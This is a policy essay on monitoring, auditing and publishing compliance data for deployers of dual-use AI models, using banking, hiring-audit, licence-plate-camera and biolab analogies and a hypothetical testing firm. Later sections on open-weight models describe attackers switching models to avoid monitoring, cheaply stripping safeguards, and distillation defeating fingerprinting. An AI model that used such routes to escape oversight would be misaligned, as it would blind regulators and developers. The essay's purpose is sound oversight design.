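A bank's auditor looks at a supplier's backups, security and recovery plans, most of which don't reveal what the supplier's other customers do. An auditor of Orrin Vale would have to read what the firm asked the model and find out whom it attacked, so the firm's clients would need much stronger protection for their secrets than a cloud company needs when a bank inspects its data centre.

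Finally, a developer would have less reason to audit its deployers than a bank has to audit its suppliers. A bank that ignores a weak supplier may become unable to serve its own customers, and its supervisor will hold it responsible, whereas the developer may lose nothing by ignoring a dangerous deployer. A law that reversed DORA's audit right should therefore require the developer to carry out audits, rather than only allow them, and to show a regulator the results.

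The register would be easier to reverse than the audit: developers and cloud companies could file a yearly list of their business customers, including resellers, and a regulator could compare it with the banks' lists of suppliers. In the code checker example, the bank's register should at least list the software company. If the tool supported critical work, the register might also list the companies behind it, and the programmer's employer could then learn whose model it was using.

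### Suspicious activity reports

Anti-money-laundering law is the closest of the three to monitoring deployers for misuse, because it makes banks look for customers who are doing something wrong. In the United States, a bank has four main duties:

- It checks who a new customer is, and for most companies who owns them.
- It watches transactions for activity that doesn't fit the customer's business.
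- It reports suspicious activity to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury, usually within 30 days of noticing it. It must not tell the customer.
- It has someone independent of the compliance team test whether all this works.

The secrecy rule is an important difference from the AI systems described earlier. Under Anthropic's new safeguards, the customer's security team receives the alert and investigates it. That works if a rogue employee is responsible, but if the firm's owners are responsible, the alert warns them. When an alert suggests the whole firm is involved, a developer could keep it secret from the customer.

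The main problem with suspicious activity reports is their number. According to FinCEN, American firms filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 banks and found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports at the median bank. In Europe, the police agency Europol estimated in 2017 that about 10% of such reports led to further investigation.

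These figures probably understate how useful the reports are. Banks want to file fewer of them, so their lobby group had a reason to publicise a low number. Investigators can also search the reports without contacting the bank, and a report that nobody needs today may help identify a suspect three years later. But even if the true share were five times the American figure, four in five reports would still go unused.

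Banks file so many reports on suspicious customers because regulators can punish them for missing one but rarely object to an unnecessary report. An AI law could easily create the same incentive. If deployers risked a fine only for alerts they failed to pass on, Orrin Vale would send a regulator all 31 of its alerts, 29 of which came from authorised tests. It would be better for the firm to report the alert it couldn't explain and the out-of-range scan, and let an auditor check a sample of the rest.

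In October 2025 FinCEN and the US banking regulators began to reduce some of the work by telling banks that they needn't document every decision not to file a suspicious activity report. The EU is centralising its supervision instead. A new Anti-Money Laundering Authority is taking over anti-money-laundering work from the European Banking Authority, according to Moody's *EU authorities set out regulatory priorities for 2026*. From 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial groups. Neither change directly tests whether investigators will use more of the reports.

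### Foreign banks and resellers of model access

Suppose a shop in Estonia pays a supplier in Texas in dollars. The shop's bank may have no American branch, so it sends the payment through an account at a bank in New York, known as its correspondent. The New York bank knows the Estonian bank but has never dealt with the shop. Similarly, a developer that sells model access through a reseller may know the reseller well but know nothing about the reseller's clients.

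American law deals with this by making the New York bank investigate the foreign bank. It must consider the foreign bank's business, home supervision and money-laundering controls. It can't open an account for a "shell bank", which has no physical presence anywhere, unless a regulated bank owns the shell bank. For some high-risk foreign banks, it must also find out whether they let other foreign banks use the account, since that would put another bank between the New York bank and the real customer.

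Each of these checks has an AI equivalent. Before approving a reseller, a developer could ask how the reseller checks its clients, whether it has real staff and premises, and whether it sells access to other resellers. Anthropic already asks some of these questions about products in its verified access programme.

The American rules also let the government subpoena a foreign bank's records. If the foreign bank neither complies nor challenges the subpoena, the government can order the New York bank to close the foreign bank's account within ten business days. The threat works even if the New York bank has no access to the foreign bank's files. A developer could put a similar rule in its contracts, giving a reseller ten business days to produce a client's records or lose access to the model. The developer should also be able to suspend the client at once, since ten days is a long time during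 an attack.

US rules require a bank to pass on the sender's name and address with most transfers of $3,000 or more, so the New York bank can at least check the shop's name against a sanctions list. Developers often lack such information, because requests to a model carry no equivalent unless the reseller adds one, as LLM Gateway does with its "safety identifier". If developers required such an identifier, they could cut off one client without cutting off the whole reseller.

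These checks can fail badly if the foreign bank lies. In 2022 Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to commit bank fraud. According to the US Justice Department, it had misled American banks about the customers and controls of its Estonian branch, which moved about $160 billion through them for customers based outside Estonia. A reseller could likewise lie on a questionnaire, so the developer should sometimes ask it for the records of a few clients that the developer picks from the traffic.

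Stricter checks also hurt honest customers. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, partly because large banks decided some customers weren't worth the trouble. If developers were liable for everything a reseller's clients did, they might drop small resellers and those in poorer countries, even careful ones.

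### What banks have that AI deployers lack

These arrangements work as well as they do mainly because banks need licences and have permanent supervisors.

| Condition | A bank | Orrin Vale Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Needs one to operate, and can lose it | Needs no AI licence |
| Supervisor | Examiners who know the firm and can demand its records | None for its use of AI |
| Records | Five years for many anti-money-laundering records in the US | 14 months of logs, because its contract says so |
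| Standard forms | Regulators set the fields | Nobody has agreed on a template |
| Protection when it reports | US law shields it from customers' lawsuits over suspicious activity reports | A client could sue it for revealing secrets |

The licence may be the most important of these, because it lets the supervisor know which firms exist. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or about 0.18 per firm, according to National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*. An AI regulator couldn't calculate that rate for deployers because it doesn't know how many there are. A licence also makes the threat of punishment more serious, because a bank that loses its licence has to close, whereas Orrin Vale can replace a model it loses with a rival's.

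Licences and supervisors do not guarantee compliance. TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in the United States in 2024, after leaving about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for roughly six years. It had a licence, examiners and independent tests throughout. AI deployers would start with none of these, so their first results would probably be worse.

Some of the missing conditions would be easy to supply. A law could protect deployers from lawsuits by clients they report for suspected misuse, and developers could agree on one reporting form. Licensing every business with a chatbot would be very expensive and would add little safety. Developers already approve individual customers for loosened safeguards, which works like a narrow private licence. A regulator could build on this by requiring developers to share their lists of approved customers and tell one another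 when they remove someone for misuse.

Financial supervisors could also start with the deployers they already supervise. An examiner checking a bank's technology could ask whether anyone there uses a model with loosened cyber safeguards, who approved it and where the logs are. Some of this scrutiny might extend to Orrin Vale through its clients. If Orrin Vale tests a European bank's systems on an ongoing basis, the bank may have to list the company in its DORA register and secure the right to audit it. The bank also knows which tests it authorised, which the developer can't establish from the traffic alone. Orrin Vale's hospital clients have no such duty under DORA, so oversight of its work for them would still depend on the developer's checks.

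## Publishing compliance data

Orrin Vale Testing's hospital clients can't audit the firm, but they could check its record if somebody published it. Publication could also show whether developers and regulators are doing their own checks. The benefit and the risk depend on whether the publisher releases a list of deployers, aggregate statistics, named audit results or the underlying logs.

### Four levels of publication

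| Material | Who would use it | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| List of deployers with loosened safeguards | Clients choosing a testing firm; developers looking for customers that a rival has removed | Tells thieves whose log-ins to steal; shows rivals who a developer's customers are |
| Aggregate statistics | Legislators, researchers, insurers | Small groups can give a firm away; totals without context mislead |
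| Named audit results | Clients, insurers, investors | Exposes weaknesses the firm hasn't fixed; a minor error can cost it work |
| Underlying logs | Journalists, researchers, victims tracing an attack | Reveals clients' code and security flaws, staff names and working attack methods |

If the list of approved firms were public, a criminal who could never get approval for Anthropic's Red Team tier could pick the smallest firm on it and try to trick one of its testers into giving up a password. A hospital only needs to know whether the firm it is about to hire has approval. A web page for checking one firm by name would give the hospital most of the benefit of the full list, though a criminal who already had a firm in mind could use it too.

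Publishing aggregate statistics does the least damage. Britain's published grades for export inspections show that most exporters make mistakes, without naming the exporters. Named results, such as the US crash data on automated vehicles, put more pressure on each company, but readers may punish the company that reports most carefully. Logs reveal the most, and publishing Orrin Vale's logs in full would be indefensible.

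### New York's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to score or rank people for jobs or promotion to publish audit results under their own names. Under Local Law 144, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must post a summary on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. These employers are deployers in the ordinary sense, since most of them lease the software from another company.

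The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in late 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12.

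These numbers look terrible, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same tool and only one of them would have to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself which side of the line it is on, and no outsider can see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. An employer with nothing on its website might therefore:

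- not use such a tool;
- use one but not know about the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be keeping it private;
- send its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have posted everything on a page that nobody can find.

*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Researchers could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't tell which of the others were exempt and which were violating the law. Of the 26 employers that replied when contacted, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

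The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Keeping a bad audit private can cost less than publishing it. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on the published figures could cost much more.

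### Who checked the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. In testimony, DCWP said it hadn't received a significant number of them and took an "education-first approach". But a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

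DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's audit of the department's first two years of enforcement, published in December 2025. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

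The department had a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department also acknowledged its limited technical skills, yet didn't consistently ask the city's technology office for help. The audits were public, but neither job seekers nor the regulator had read them properly.

The law was still in force in November 2026. The department that enforces it has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. The department also issued a warning this autumn about harmful decisions by algorithms.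 Unlike job seekers, its staff can ask an employer how much weight it gives a score. But the published record will stay hard to interpret as long as employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

Connecticut's law, by contrast, requires employers to give applicants and employees a written notice with details such as the tool's name and purpose. The law, which takes effect in October 2027, does not require a bias audit, and the notices give researchers no data to compare.

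A scheme for deployers of dual-use models could avoid New York's main problem, which is that firms decide for themselves whether they are covered, because a developer already knows which accounts have loosened safeguards. If those deployers had to file a report even when they had nothing to declare, failing to file would be a breach. New York's list of its own agencies' AI tools has a weaker arrangement, since it relies on the agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026).

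### What Flock Safety's search logs revealed

Flock Safety sells police access to a network of roadside cameras that record passing licence plates. The police are much like AI deployers, because they use another company's powerful system and outsiders normally can't see why they use it. Each search leaves a log entry, which until recently could include the officer's name, the plate and the reason for the search.

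The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public records requests to obtain data on more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds of the searches related to protests, including at least 38 by the police in Tulsa, Oklahoma. 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country* counts more than 50 federal, state and local agencies that ran such searches, including Border Patrol. In a later article, EFF described three agencies that had searched for activists from an animal rights group. It also found more than 80 agencies that had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people as search terms, often without mentioning a crime.

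The protest searches made up less than 0.01% of the total, so no yearly statistic would have revealed them. EFF found them because officers had typed their reasons in their own words. Some of the searches may have been proper, for instance if someone committed a crime at a protest. EFF, which campaigns on this issue, argued in May 2026 that police search the cameras for "virtually any whim" because they don't need a warrant. It's impossible to tell from the log entries alone how many searches had a good reason.

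Flock then made the logs less informative. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes a police reply to a records request. According to the reply, the logs shared across the network have omitted plates, vehicle details and officers' names since 11 December 2025 to protect officers and active investigations. The website, which is critical of Flock, adds that officers now choose a reason from a menu. An officer who would once have typed the name of a protest might now choose a general category, and the log would no longer show that the search concerned a protest.

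The privacy problem was real, however, because many police departments had released logs without removing the license plate numbers. According to 404 Media, EFF chose not to publish its unredacted copies because they could expose people the police had searched for, while HaveIBeenFlocked lets visitors look up individual plates. HaveIBeenFlocked quotes a warning that stalkers, abusive partners and business rivals could use such data, and responds that the logs contain only what users typed into the search box, not the cameras' records of where everyone drove. That limits the harm, but someone can still learn that the police had searched for a particular car.

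Virginia's legislature had already chosen to publish totals and keep the logs private. A 2025 law limits the purposes for which police can search license plate camera data and requires each agency to report its use every year to the state police, who compile the figures. It also exempts the search logs from public records requests, so an outside group would find it much harder to repeat EFF's work there.

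Orrin Vale is a private company, so nobody could get its logs directly from the firm through a public records request. Redacting them would also be harder than deleting plate numbers from Flock's logs, since a prompt may itself be a client's code. But the most revealing part of Flock's logs was the reason for each search, and a developer could collect reasons separately from prompts. If testers had to enter a short reason and a permission reference for each job, a researcher could study those entries without seeing any prompts.

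### Totals without names: dangerous biological materials

American laboratories that hold anthrax bacteria, certain bird flu viruses or similar materials must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects them. Two government agencies run it jointly, one for public health and one for agriculture. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) says the yearly reports aim to help the public understand this work and how the government oversees it. These are some of the 2024 figures from the Federal Select Agent Program:

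| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| People refused access after a security check | 18 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9: one recovered, eight that were record-keeping errors |
| Reported releases | 273, none of which caused illness or spread outside the lab |
| Matters passed to the FBI | 14 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

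The report names no laboratory, but it is more useful than many reports that do. It gives the number of registered organisations, so a reader can judge whether nine losses is a lot. It also explains that eight of the nine were paperwork errors. Given only the count, a reader would assume that nine deadly samples had disappeared.

The latest inspection figures cover 2025, when the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days. Nearly all the late reports followed a 43-day lapse in government funding. Inspectors found two problems serious enough to require immediate action. Seven of the 164 reports were for inspections in 2024, and the total leaves out 12 inspections from December 2025 whose reports weren't ready. That implies about 169 inspections in 2025, down from 196 the year before. The funding lapse may explain part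 of the fall.

With totals like these, the public has to rely on the regulator's judgement. There were no suspensions in 2024, which could mean that laboratories behaved well or that the programme was lenient, and the key statistics don't include the share of inspections that found a serious fault. The figures also arrive late. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* dates the release of the 2024 report to 10 September 2025, about eight months after the year ended, and a delay that long would matter more for AI.

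Publishing results for small groups could also identify individual organisations. About 3% of the registered organisations, or roughly seven, have laboratories at the highest safety level. If a report showed that one of them had failed an inspection, specialists might well guess which. The same would be true of the few firms that Anthropic approves for work on power grids. A regulator should combine any group of fewer than about ten firms with the next group.

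### What the state AI laws will publish

California's and Illinois's frontier laws cover only developers, but they show which documents legislators think the public should see. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the California law, which took effect in January 2026. Another National Law Review article covers the Illinois act, which the governor signed in July 2026. The last column shows what a version for deployers could add.

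| | California | Illinois | A version for deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, for large developers | Public from 2028, for large developers | A short public policy on client permission and access |
| Report on each new model | Public | Public | Types of work the firm does with the model |
| Independent audit | Not required | Yearly from 2028; summary and redacted report public | Number of firms audited and faults found, by level of access |
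| Serious incidents | Reported to the state | Reported to the state | Totals, including misuse that someone stopped in time |

Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must also produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the incidents. In both states, companies publish their plans but report incidents to the state. Singer and colleagues say California aims to generate evidence for later policy.

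The published documents may contain very little about deployers. Illinois's list of topics for a safety framework includes the security of unreleased weights and the developer's own use of its models, but not checks on customers. Without looking at a single verified customer, an auditor could find that Anthropic followed its framework perfectly. The simplest improvement would be for the developer's own report to state how many customers use models with loosened safeguards, how many it audited, and how many it suspended.

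### The First Amendment objection

The US Constitution's protection of free speech also limits the government's power to make someone speak. A deployer could argue that a duty to publish its failings violates that protection.

The government's best precedent is *Zauderer* (1985). The Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer whose ads said losing clients owed no fees to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or too burdensome. The number of people at Orrin Vale with access to a model is clearly factual. But courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* applies beyond advertising, so it may not cover a yearly compliance report.

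*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the government's power to require disclosures. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the notice was probably unconstitutional. *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned services the centres didn't provide and because abortion is controversial.

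The court case most similar to AI reporting is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general, who would publish the reports. Companies had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. A federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

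The usual reply is that a factual report to a regulator is different from a public statement. Businesses routinely file tax returns and accident reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), partly because the SEC was the only audience. The court didn't decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings.

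This reply is good, but confidentiality alone won't make a badly designed form constitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court that decided the X Corp. case considered a law that made online companies assess how their services might harm children. Companies had to give the assessments to the state on request, and the state kept them confidential. The court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions about harmful content.

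The content of the question therefore matters at least as much as who reads the answer. Asking a deployer how many alerts its staff reviewed should be fairly safe, but asking how its clients' use of the model might harm society invites a lawsuit and would produce a less useful answer. The risk assessments that the state frontier laws require are probably more exposed to this objection than a deployer's count of its users.

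A regulator can avoid part of the problem by publishing its own findings. If an agency audits Orrin Vale and announces the result, the agency is speaking, not the firm. The firm would still need a chance to correct errors before publication. A regulator could also make reporting a condition of a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably let an agency require approval before a model's release, even if the First Amendment protects the model's development or outputs. The government couldn't use a licence to demand any statement it liked, but counts of users and audits are clearly connected to safety.

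### A layered design

The regulator should publish some of the compliance data, but not all of it, because different readers need different amounts of detail. The costs below are rough guesses for 150 firms with loosened safeguards and exclude the audits themselves.

| Layer | Contents | Who sees it | Work per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Number of firms, tests, audits, faults, incidents, suspensions and missing reports, by level of access | Everyone | Three months for one analyst |
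| Client check | Whether a firm's approval is current; date and overall result of its last audit | Clients the firm has authorised | One day per firm |
| Regulator's file | The full list of deployers, their reports and the audit findings | The regulator; each developer for its own customers | Half a day per firm |
| Research access | Reasons for jobs, permission references and alert outcomes, without prompts or clients' names | Approved researchers, on a secure system | One or two full-time staff |

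Altogether, this takes about two or three people working full time. Clients would also see more than the public does, just as Swift's members see more about one another than outsiders do.

The regulator should name a firm publicly only for deliberate, serious or repeated breaches, and only after the firm has had time to respond and to fix any weakness an attacker could use. Orrin Vale's single out-of-range scan wouldn't qualify, but secretly selling access through the fourth key would.

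Any law that creates the regulator's file should say which parts are exempt from public records requests, because a firm that expects its client list to become public will report as little as possible. Federal law already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but arguments over what counts can last for years.

This design keeps most of the detail out of public view, so a careless regulator could hide its own mistakes along with the deployers' secrets. An outside body should re-read a sample of the regulator's files every year and publish its findings beside the regulator's. New York's comptroller did this with 32 bias audits and found 17 problems where the regulator had found one. The public learned more about enforcement from that comparison than from the audits.

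If money is short, research access is the easiest layer to postpone, because it costs the most and carries the greatest risk of a leak. But postponing it would mean missing problems that nobody thought to count. The public report can only include categories chosen in advance, and a yearly form for Flock's police customers would probably not have had a line for searches about protests.

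## Models whose weights anyone can download

Suppose Orrin Vale Testing stops paying for a developer's model and downloads an open-weight model to do the same work on its own servers. The firm could do as much harm as before, but the developer now has no customer list, no usage logs and no way to cut the firm off.

An annual report works only if someone knows it is due. The developer of a downloadable model doesn't know that Orrin Vale uses it, so it can't notice that a report is missing. Even if the firm reported voluntarily, the developer couldn't make the comparison that exposed the fourth key, because it would have no request count of its own to check against the firm's figure.

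An auditor who was let into a deployer's office could still learn a lot, because the firm may keep its own logs. But the developer has no list of deployers from which to draw a random sample, and it can't cut off a firm's access to the model for refusing an audit.

Published results would be hard to interpret. If 40 users of a model published clean audits, readers couldn't tell whether the model had 50 users or 50,000. New York City, by comparison, at least knows which employers have offices in the city.

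### Conditions in the licence

A developer can attach conditions to a download. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, tried the condition most like an annual report. Its *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) required anyone who modified a model or dataset to tell Ai2 what the new version was for before releasing it. The form took a few minutes, and Ai2 relied on people to answer honestly. To encourage openness, Ai2 wrote the licence to end for anyone who sued another user over what that user had reported.

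A user who broke the licence's use restrictions had 30 days to fix the problem. After that, Ai2 could end the licence and publicly name the violator. It also reserved the right to cut off access "remotely or otherwise", though it had no obvious way to do so once the model was on someone else's computer. The reporting duty applied only to people who released a modified version, so it did not cover someone who modified a model in secret.

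Ai2 soon dropped the duty for its most important releases. It had planned to use the new licences first for OLMo, but released OLMo's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to VentureBeat's *Truly open source LLM from AI2 to drive critical shift*. In April 2024 it also moved Dolma, OLMo's training dataset, to a simpler licence. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers were using the data in unexpected ways and needed more flexibility. Ai2 doesn't appear to have named any violators.

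Conditions that earn the developer money have had more effect. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, required products built on Kimi K2 to display the model's name if they had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to the licence text quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Under the licence for Kimi K3, released in 2026, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that almost every cloud company that resells models is above this threshold. Moonshot wants up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report cited by Exploring ChatGPT.

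These agreements give Moonshot a list of the main companies that host its model. An American developer could copy the clause and also require each host to report how many customers use the model and how many accounts it has suspended. Moonshot's list is less useful to American officials, who would probably not want reports on US companies sent to Beijing.

Enforcement has been gentle, and no developer appears to have gone to court over a use restriction on downloaded weights. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Kimi's developer, Moonshot, congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised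 commercial partnership.

### Llama and China's military researchers

Meta let people download the weights of its Llama models but banned military uses and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and helping with military decisions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body.

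Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It could do little else, because it couldn't delete the researchers' copy and had almost no chance of enforcing a licence against a foreign army. The licence gave Meta grounds to condemn the use, but this probably mattered more to Meta's reputation than to the researchers.

The discovery also depended on the researchers having described ChatBIT in a paper that June. Otherwise, Meta might never have known. The case provides little evidence of how much harm resulted, because the paper didn't establish that the army was using the tool, and an early Llama model was weak by today's standards. It is much better evidence that a developer can ban a use in its licence without being able to tell who is violating the ban.

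### Who can still see something

Although the developer loses sight of its users, several other organisations can see part of what they do.

| Who | What they could report | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that distribute models | New models, declared origins, downloads, removals | Private copies, and how anyone uses a model |
| Cloud companies that serve an open model | Customers, volume of requests, alerts, suspended accounts | Anyone who runs the model elsewhere |
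| Companies that rent out servers | Who rented the chips and for how long | Usually, which model is running and what it is asked |
| Large commercial adopters | Which models are in which products | Smaller firms, and use that staff don't declare |
| Government contractors | Models used in public work | All private use |

The cloud companies are the best place to start, because they can collect almost everything that they collect for a closed model. They can also set their own conditions, as Databricks does when it forbids customers to use Kimi models to build competing models. A regulator could require these companies to scan for attacks and report yearly totals, whoever made the model.

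Distribution sites have less information about each user. Hugging Face, one of the largest, can require people to give their contact details before downloading a model. But on at least one Ai2 model's page, anyone who fills in the form and accepts the licence gets access automatically. Nobody has checked the names collected this way, and anyone who downloads the model could pass it on.

Nobody has measured what share of use would stay unseen. The best available figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens (small units of text) in OpenRouter's American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than most companies do, so the figure could be too high for the whole economy.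 It also leaves out everyone who runs a model privately, which could make it too low.

The share of use that hosts can't see probably varies a lot with the size of the model. Few organisations own the hardware to run the largest models, so most use of those models probably passes through a host. A model that fits on a laptop could have millions of users who run it without one.

### Counting downloads and tracing copies

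Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and copy it to 1,000 machines, while an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts.

Family trees, which show what each model was built from, are more informative. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. The count of 150,000 given earlier may be from a different date or use a different definition of a derived model. Both counts leave out private versions, and uploaders can fail to declare where a model came from.

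A developer that suspects someone has renamed its model has several ways to check:

- If both sets of weights are public, software can compare them directly, because fine-tuning usually changes the numbers only slightly.
- If the suspect model is available only as a service, the developer can ask both models the same odd questions and look for the same mistakes.
- Before release, the developer can train its model to give a distinctive answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspect.

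Further training can weaken these signs. Someone can also train a new model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, which leaves no matching weights. Every check also requires access to the suspect model, so none can detect a copy on a criminal's own server.

### The House chairmen's report

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report found that this use was already widespread but much of it was "hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

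The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) in detail. The process was much like a document audit, with written answers, internal records and briefings. DoorDash had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Large adopters can therefore say which models they use when someone with authority asks. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that, in response to the questions, Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

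The report is weaker on the danger of using these models. Uren calls its treatment of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that DoorDash already treats all the models' output as untrusted.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations do include a form of disclosure, an AI "bill of materials" that lists a product's components (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also include a standard for where companies get their models. If the code checker came with a bill of materials, the bank's programmer could find out which model the tool used. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work, and contractors would have to know which models they were running to comply. Government bodies may need the same check, since one US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

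The Trump administration has discussed going further by making companies disclose on their own websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, describes this as a way to "name and shame" companies without new restrictions. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, welcomed the idea, but it wasn't clear whether it had much support inside the administration.

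Either kind of disclosure would help a buyer who worries about hidden flaws or dependence on China, but it would do little to reveal misuse. The list would include Airbnb's customer service agent but not a gang that used the same model to break into banks. A rule limited to Chinese models would also leave out American ones, which people can misuse in the same way.

### Whether monitoring drives users to open models

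If developers monitor their customers closely, people with something to hide may switch to open models, whose use nobody monitors. Honest customers would still have to file reports and undergo audits, but the developer could no longer monitor the people it most wanted to find. This can happen only if an open model is good enough for the job and the user can run it privately.

Open models are now good enough for some serious attacks. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, a figure cited in congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026). The gap has recently been shorter in cybersecurity. According to the chairmen's report, an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete attack programs about as well as Mythos Preview.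 Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Attackers are already using models with downloadable weights. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike as saying that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The hackers may have been avoiding monitoring, but they may instead have chosen DeepSeek for its price or because they could change its settings.

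Running a large model in private is harder. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download. A server with eight 288-gigabyte chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold it. At roughly $5 an hour per chip, renting the server for a week would cost about $6,700. A criminal gang could easily afford this, but the rental company would have a traceable account and payment. Buying the server would avoid that but would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars. Smaller models are much cheaper to run in private but less capable.

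The argument is therefore strong for skilled attackers who need only what open models can already do. It is much weaker for people who steal a company's key, staff who misuse their employer's account, and careless firms, since none of them chose the model with monitoring in mind. It also doesn't apply to abilities that only closed models have. If open models take five months to catch up, monitoring and verified access give defenders five months to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same tools.

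Monitoring can also drive away honest users. In July the House Homeland Security Committee worried that American cyber defenders would have to choose between restricted US models and cheap Chinese ones. Price probably influences most companies more than monitoring does, since US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Still, a testing firm that waits weeks for approval has a good reason to download a model instead. Developers should keep approvals fast and forms short. Regulators should apply the same checks to every cloud company that serves a powerful model, open or closed, so that customers gain less privacy by switching.

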